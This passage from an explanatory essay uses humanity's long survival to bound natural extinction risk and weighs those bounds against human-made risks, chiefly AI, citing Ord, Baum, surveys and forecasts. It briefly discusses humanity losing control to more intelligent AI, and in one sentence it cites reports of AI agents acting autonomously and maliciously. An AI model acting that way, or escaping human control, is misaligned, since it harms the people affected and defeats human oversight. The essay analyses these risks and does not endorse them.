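The best evidence about f comes from Toba, a volcano in Indonesia that erupted about 74,000 years ago and ejected roughly ten times the material needed to count as a super-eruption. Some researchers argued in the 1990s that it nearly wiped out our species, because human DNA seemed to show evidence of a population crash at about the same time. Ord noted that the dates no longer appear to match. Most other great apes show no crash at that time either, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans.

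Climate records had been too coarse to show how severe Toba's effects were. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, used mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, where each wet and dry season leaves its own layer. The wet-season layer is dark. The dry-season layer is pale with diatoms, a kind of algae, because cool and windy weather stirs up nutrients. The team found Toba's ash near the top of a dark layer. Above it were an unusually thick pale layer and then a thin dark one, signs of a cool dry season followed by weak rains. The disturbance lasted about 18 months at most. By comparing it with a later natural cooling in the same mud, the team estimated that Toba cooled the region by no more than about 0.5°C. They concluded that the eruption probably had little effect on people in Africa.

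Toba's effects may have been worse elsewhere. In south-eastern Arabia, *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (2026) reports a gap in human occupation between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, with different stone tools before and after, and suggests that Toba may have wiped out the local population. But a 20,000-year gap could have many causes, and the climate there may have been hostile for much of it. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) finds that people were present both before and after the eruption in northern India, which is far closer to the volcano. The damage from an eruption can also be uneven within a region. About 7,300 years ago the Kikai-Akahoya eruption devastated southern Japan, and *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene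 Japan* (2026) finds that populations right next to the volcano collapsed while some others nearby grew.

If Toba barely changed the weather in Africa, as the evidence from Lake Chala suggests, then people there never faced a volcanic winter, and their survival is little evidence that humans can withstand one. Park and colleagues also date the eruption to the northern winter, when its haze would have spread more into the northern hemisphere and cooled the large landmasses there most. Billions of people now live on those landmasses, where few lived 74,000 years ago.

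Geneticists have also debated whether our ancestors nearly died out much earlier. In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues reported in *Science* that modern genomes pointed to a population crash about 930,000 years ago, which left only about 1,280 breeding individuals for more than 100,000 years. Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song have since argued that the signal is probably a statistical artefact, and Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula judged the evidence for a severe crash insufficient. Even if the crash happened, the bounds would not change, because the lineage survived. It would mean that something nearly ended the lineage, but also that a tiny population then survived natural hazards for thousands of generations.

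### What has changed is the people

All these checks treat risk as a property of the hazard alone. Baum objects that risk also depends on exposure (which people are in the hazard's path) and vulnerability (how much harm they suffer). The hazards may have stayed much the same, but exposure and vulnerability have changed, and he considers deep history "at most a weak source of information" about the present risk from most hazards.

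Solar storms are his clearest example. The 1859 Carrington event disrupted telegraph systems, and estimates of how often a storm that size occurs range from once every 100 years to once every 500. *Homo sapiens* must have lived through between 400 and 2,000 of them. They did early humans no harm, so our having survived them is no evidence of what one would do to power grids and satellites. A storm that size today could cost trillions of dollars, and recovery could take several years.

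Small asteroids can also be more dangerous now than in the past. Some explode with the force of a nuclear weapon, and a government that mistook one for an attack could start a nuclear war. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space prompted some kind of military reaction. His scenario for extinction is a disaster that leaves subsistence farming as the only way to survive, at a future time when there are no subsistence farmers.

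Ord thinks the changes mostly favour us. He told Wiblin and colleagues that humans spent about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years in Africa alone, so a disaster on one continent might have been enough to end the species. People now live on many continents, grow many more kinds of crop and have many new technologies. This is a good argument about extinction, because the species needs only one group of survivors that can sustain itself. It is a much weaker argument about the collapse of civilisation, because a large disaster may destroy the trade and technology that help people through a moderate one.

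Baum cares about collapse because he is measuring something different. He defines the moral weight of a catastrophe c as

w(c) = (expected future value lost through c) / (expected future value lost through extinction).

If civilisation would almost certainly recover from a collapse, w is close to zero and the low rate of natural extinction is most of what matters. If recovery is doubtful, w could be large, and natural hazards could matter a great deal even if they never threaten to kill everyone. Baum does not estimate w. Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expect survivors to recover in most cases, while Baum and several co-authors were less optimistic in a 2019 analysis.

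The survival formula is little help in estimating the risk of collapse. Civilisation in any form is about 10,000 years old, and putting t = 10,000 into the formula with L = 0.1 gives a ceiling of 1 in 43 per century. Even a ceiling that low depends on treating the first farming villages and the present global economy as the same system.

Most of this disagreement is therefore about different quantities. The chance of natural extinction can be below 1 in 870 per century while the chance that a natural event brings down civilisation is many times higher. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention an asteroid that sets off a nuclear war, and exclude the added risk from their bound because they class it as anthropogenic. Baum thinks the distinction between natural and anthropogenic risk has no meaning in such a case, but relabelling the risk does not change its size. He also accepts the core of their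 argument, that humanity's long history makes natural hazards that nobody could survive, known or unknown, very improbable.

### Diseases that used to stay local

With pandemics, by contrast, the dispute is about extinction. Baum builds on a 2018 argument by David Manheim. For most of human history, a lethal new disease might have killed one isolated population without spreading further or leaving a clear trace for archaeologists. Air travel could now spread the same disease around the world. People also have more contact with wild animals now that there are far more of us, and factory farms give infections another route into humans. Baum concludes that the track record is compatible with even a high chance of extinction from natural disease today.

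"Compatible with" is a weak claim, and there is evidence on the other side. Isolation can make an epidemic worse, because a population rarely exposed to a disease has little resistance to it. *Population isolation predicts the severity of historical human epidemics* tests for this pattern in people, after biologists found it in many other organisms. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that European diseases killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. More travel spreads new infections faster, but it also leaves fewer populations that have never been exposed to common ones.

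A disease that killed 90% of a population would still leave survivors. To cause extinction, it would have to reach almost every community on Earth and be extraordinarily lethal, or else make nearly everyone infertile. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to do this alone, though they think one could contribute to an extinction with several causes. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* (2022) cites an informal survey of participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk in Oxford. Their median estimates were a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100, and a 0.05% chance that one would cause extinction. The extinction estimate is equivalent to about 1 in 1,800 per century, which is below the *Homo sapiens* bound but well above the genus bound.

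Ord accepts much of Manheim's case. He excludes pandemics from natural risks because human activity has plausibly made them more dangerous, so the survival argument is no longer safe to use. He still puts the risk from naturally arising pandemics at about 1 in 10,000 per century, partly because of that argument. He reasons that the changes roughly offset one another, with denser travel raising the risk and the germ theory of disease, antibiotics, quarantine and a more widely spread population lowering it. He admits that it is hard to be sure how they balance. His estimate is therefore a judgement about modern conditions that the 200,000-year record can't confirm.

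Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a way to use the bound even here. Suppose someone claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending humanity. The total natural risk in the past was almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year, so if the claim is right, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk from disease by at least 14. The factor is 87 using the 1-in-87,000 bound and 870 using the genus bound. These are minimums, because each bound covers every natural hazard and disease was only one of them. A 14-fold increase would mean that 13/14 of the present risk, or 93%, came from modern conditions.

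On Manheim's account, the risk could easily have risen by a factor of 14. If diseases used to burn out within one isolated group, the chance that one would end the species was close to zero, and almost any risk today would be an enormous multiple of it. The calculation therefore can't rule out a claim that depends on such an increase, but anyone who makes that claim has to explain what has changed. Smaller claims don't need that explanation, because a natural disease with a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing extinction would fit under the *Homo sapiens* bound even without any increase from modern travel.

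## What a low natural risk implies about human-made risks such as AI

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that anthropogenic extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, although they admit that judging the anthropogenic side "relies far more on speculation". Ord argues the same way in *The Precipice*. The argument has three premises:

1. The natural risk of extinction is below a small ceiling, such as 1 in 870 per century.
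2. There is no such ceiling for new technologies, because our ancestors never faced them.
3. Separate evidence puts the anthropogenic risk above the natural ceiling.

If these claims are true, most of the extinction risk that humanity now faces is human-made. The upper bound on natural risk and the separate evidence about human-made risk are enough on their own to support that conclusion. Humanity's long survival sets no such bound on the risk from technology, so nobody can use it to reject the separate evidence.

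The 200,000-year track record supports only the claim that natural risk is low. As Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, "This doesn't show that the anthropogenic risks are high." Surviving 2,000 centuries is a reason to lower the estimate of extinction risk from asteroids, but not from new technologies. Suppose you start by estimating the risk of extinction per century at 1% from natural causes and 1% from anthropogenic ones, then cut the natural estimate to 1 in 870. The anthropogenic share of the total rises from half to about 90%, but the anthropogenic risk is still 1%, and the total falls from 2% to about 1.1%.

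Ord thought the record might also be slight evidence that human-made risk is lower. If humans survived partly because they are resilient, and not just because few disasters struck, that resilience would also help them after a human-made disaster. For example, humans survived glacial periods. But temperatures then ranged from today's level to much colder, so this is little evidence that humans would survive in a much hotter world.

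### How high the anthropogenic risk has to be

Let R be the total risk of extinction per century and c the natural ceiling. Natural causes can account for at most c, so the anthropogenic share of the total is at least

1 − c/R.

The table gives this minimum share, rounded down, for three of the ceilings on natural risk.

| Total extinction risk per century | Ceiling of 1 in 145 (near-certain) | Ceiling of 1 in 870 (L = 0.1) | Ceiling of 1 in 8,700 (genus *Homo*, L = 0.1) |
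|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| 1% | 31% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.1% | No minimum | No minimum | 88% |
| 0.01% | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |

If natural extinction risk is at most 1 in 870 per century (about 0.115%), then at least 88% of a total risk of 1% per century would be anthropogenic. If the total is 1 in 1,000, natural causes could account for all of it under this ceiling. The genus ceiling, which is lower but less reliable, would still imply that some of it is anthropogenic. AI alone poses a greater extinction risk than all natural hazards combined if its risk is above 1 in 870 per century.

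The near-certain ceiling of 1 in 145 gives a much weaker result. Most of a 1% total risk could then be natural, and human-made causes must make up at least half only if the total exceeds about 1.4%. The inference is therefore strong for people who already put the total at several per cent, but weak if their estimate is well below 1%.

### Where Ord's figures come from

Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years are mostly far above these thresholds. He discussed several of them with Wiblin and colleagues, and MichaelA went through others in the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

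| Source of risk | Ord's 2020 estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks, such as lasting tyranny or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
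| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord's AI figure is the product of two judgements, neither of which is based on the survival record. He gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. He worries because humans, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, control their own future through their intelligence and ability to work together, and more intelligent AI would remove that advantage. Someone who accepts the 50% would have to put the chance of losing control below 1 in 435 to bring the product under 1 in 870.

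Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics depends on what people might try to do. Natural diseases evolve to spread, and they kill their hosts only where that helps them spread. Someone designing a weapon can aim to kill as many people as possible. Ord thinks scientists who modify diseases for research contribute little of the risk, because the modified versions are only somewhat worse than the wild ones. He worries more about biological warfare and groups that want to kill everyone.

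When Ord gave the talk *The Precipice Revisited* in February 2024, he thought that none of his main figures had "moved that far". In his view, climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and pandemic and AI risk had each changed in both directions. He found it somewhat reassuring that language models learn a great deal about human values from text and are not inherently agents that pursue goals, but he expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of them. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, which weaken this reassurance.

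Ord's 1 in 10 cannot be used directly in the threshold calculation because it includes outcomes in which humanity permanently loses control of its future but survives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a collapse of civilisation would not guarantee extinction, because some people depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. The calculation therefore also needs an estimate of the fraction of these AI catastrophes that would kill everyone. If that fraction were 1 in 87, AI's extinction risk would equal the 1-in-870 ceiling, and if it were about 1 in 15, the risk would equal the near-certain ceiling.

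### Can anyone check such numbers?

Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, objects that there is no reason to think Ord's figures are calibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in six of the days they give a 1-in-6 chance of rain. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can test a forecast of it that way. Estimates differ widely even for asteroids, whose past impacts can be counted from the Moon's craters. Ord puts the risk at 1 in a million per century, while Stern cites Jean-Marc Salotti's estimate of 1 in 300 million. Stern would rank AI much lower than Ord does, but gives no figure. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar argument about AI forecasts.

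Both asteroid estimates are far below the upper bound, so the 300-fold gap between them doesn't weaken the argument. The argument only requires AI risk to be above about 0.1%, not 10%. A critic who is confident that it is lower is also relying on an uncalibrated probability. It would be more consistent to refuse to give any number for AI risk. Natural risk would still be low, but there would be no AI figure to compare it with.

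Ord wrote that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". MichaelA found this surprisingly precise for such a topic and joked that the true range might be a factor of 10 to 50. A commenter pointed out that rounding to the nearest power of ten can change a number by a factor of about 3. If Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI were 50 times too high, the risk of an AI catastrophe would be 1 in 500. Extinction risk from AI would then exceed the upper bound on natural extinction risk only if more than half of those catastrophes were extinctions.

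MichaelA also could not tell what the AI estimate covers. It might include only systems that pursue their own goals, or also systems that make catastrophic mistakes and systems that faithfully serve a tyrant. The 1 in 30 estimate for unforeseen anthropogenic risks also surprised him. Natural and anthropogenic risks differ most here, because humanity's survival puts an upper bound on the risk from undiscovered natural hazards but not on the risk from technologies that nobody has invented.

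Another reason for caution is that when people rank many uncertain estimates, the top one is often there partly because it is an overestimate.

### Kennedy's odds

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give two examples of human-made risks that might exceed their bound. President Kennedy thought that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of ending in nuclear war. The authors suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out sunlight. Taking the lower of Kennedy's odds, the risk of extinction that year was

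1/3 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 3,000.

This is almost five times the near-certain ceiling of 1 in 14,500 per year, and 29 times the looser ceiling of 1 in 87,000.

The paper gives no evidence for its 0.1% chance that a nuclear war would cause human extinction. The example would still work with a smaller chance, because the risk in 1962 would have exceeded the near-certain ceiling at anything above 1 in 4,800, and the less certain one at anything above 1 in 29,000. But Ord, who co-wrote the paper, said in his 2024 talk that there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. He expects those arsenals to grow. The lack of a known pathway does not make the chance zero, but it leaves little reason to prefer 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, the risk in 1962 would have been below both ceilings.

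The calculation also compares perhaps the most dangerous year of the nuclear age with a limit on a long-run average. If 1962 had been the only dangerous year in the 81 since the first nuclear weapons, the average risk would be 1 in 243,000 per year, which is below the looser ceiling. Ord's estimate for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 per century, is also slightly below the ceiling of 1 in 870 per century, even though his estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe, not just extinction.

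The paper's other example is a rough estimate from 2009 of a 1% chance that climate change warms the planet by 20°C, which would make most of it too hot for people. This now looks much too high. In his talk, Ord reported that the UN's climate panel thinks it 95% likely that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cause less than 5°C of warming. Even at 5°C per doubling, warming would reach 20°C only at about sixteen times the pre-industrial concentration. Wiblin and colleagues cite models in which burning all the accessible fossil fuels produces 9 to 13°C of warming by 2300. The case for a high human-made risk therefore depends mainly on engineered pandemics and AI, where the estimates are hardest to check.

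### A short record is not evidence of danger

A short survival record is not evidence that a new technology is dangerous. Baum's formula for things that have never failed, 1/(3n), where n is the number of years without failure, gives an extinction risk of 0.4% per year for 81 years of nuclear weapons. For a three-year-old technology it gives 11%. That figure is high only because the record is short, and it would be the same for an AI system or a new design of bicycle.

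The survival formula gives similarly loose upper limits. At L = 0.1, the limit for nuclear weapons is 2.8% per year, and a species facing that rate would have a 6% chance of lasting a century. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, so the limit rules out very little. We need other evidence to judge whether a new technology is dangerous, such as how it works, how often it has nearly caused a disaster and who can use it.

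A short record can contain some of that evidence. Wiblin told Ord he was reassured that disasters killing millions of people happen less often than he would have predicted. Ord agreed that this suggests people rarely want to cause such harm, or that others often stop them. But if a thousand times as many people gain the means to do it, the past is a poor guide to how often it will happen.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that the 300,000-year history of *Homo sapiens* is far too short to show that general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. Horseshoe crabs and their relatives have lasted 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long. He also argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it, and calls this the existential risk paradox. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop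 farming and only another 10,000 to build nuclear weapons. Klotz infers that any intelligent species might soon become able to destroy itself, and that even well-aligned AI could inherit the problem.

Klotz is right about the limits of the survival record. At L = 0.1, surviving 300,000 years leaves open extinction rates of up to 1 in 130,000 per year, and a species facing that rate would have practically no chance of lasting 450 million years. But the record doesn't support his pessimism either. He compares a single species with some of the longest-lived lineages on Earth, each made up of many species, and he bases his claim about what intelligent species do on one case. The worrying part of his argument is his list of weapons and technologies, which would be just as worrying if humans were ten times older. Ord drew the opposite lesson from the horseshoe crab, telling Wiblin and colleagues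 that it shows how long humanity might last if it could protect itself as well as the crab has.

### Surveys and forecasts of AI risk

Most recent estimates of AI risk are far above the natural ceiling, but few of them measure extinction alone. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median is about 43 times the 1-in-870 ceiling, but the question set no time limit and included outcomes that people would survive. Other wordings produced similar medians, including one of 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist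 Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. In another survey, described in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers stated their concerns in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. This is compatible with the first survey, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something more likely.

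In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median forecast from an expert panel in May and June 2026 was a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Extinction risk from AI would reach the natural ceiling over the same years if about 4% of those catastrophes killed everyone in the slow case, or about 0.9% in the rapid case. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction itself at more than 10% within a decade, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). That is hundreds of times the natural ceiling for ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20%, but Scribner reports that he told CNN anyone who offers such numbers is "just making a wild guess".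 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) finds a median estimate of 10% across 241 models. The models learned from human writing about AI risk, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

### Which risks to reduce first

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that people with limited resources may do better to focus on human-made risks. But they add that reducing natural risks could still be cost-effective, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Even a small risk can be a good target if it is cheap to reduce. MichaelA notes that Ord's estimates mainly measure the scale of each problem, not how easy it is to make progress on it or how many people already work on it.

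Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in a million from an asteroid and 1 in 10 from AI. Halving the asteroid risk would lower the total risk by 1 in 2 million. Cutting the AI risk by one part in 200,000 would achieve the same, so on Ord's figures AI is the better target even if progress is very hard. But it is harder to know whether work on AI has helped. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found, while a project meant to make AI safer might achieve nothing or make matters worse.

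Some people argue that even tiny reductions in extinction risk justify almost any amount of spending. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* quotes a blogger who assumes a 0.01% chance that 10^52 people could live in the future, and calculates that lowering the risk by 1 in 10^20 would be worth 10^28 lives. The same calculation would justify spending on asteroids, volcanoes and AI alike, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

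Timing is a better reason to put anthropogenic risks first. Leaving natural hazards unaddressed for another century probably carries less than a 1 in 870 chance of extinction. If Ord's total of 1 in 6 per century is right and stays the same, humanity has only a 16% chance of getting through the next ten centuries without an existential catastrophe. Some precautions would help with both kinds of risk. Ways of growing food without much sunlight, for example, would be as useful after a nuclear war as after a super-eruption.
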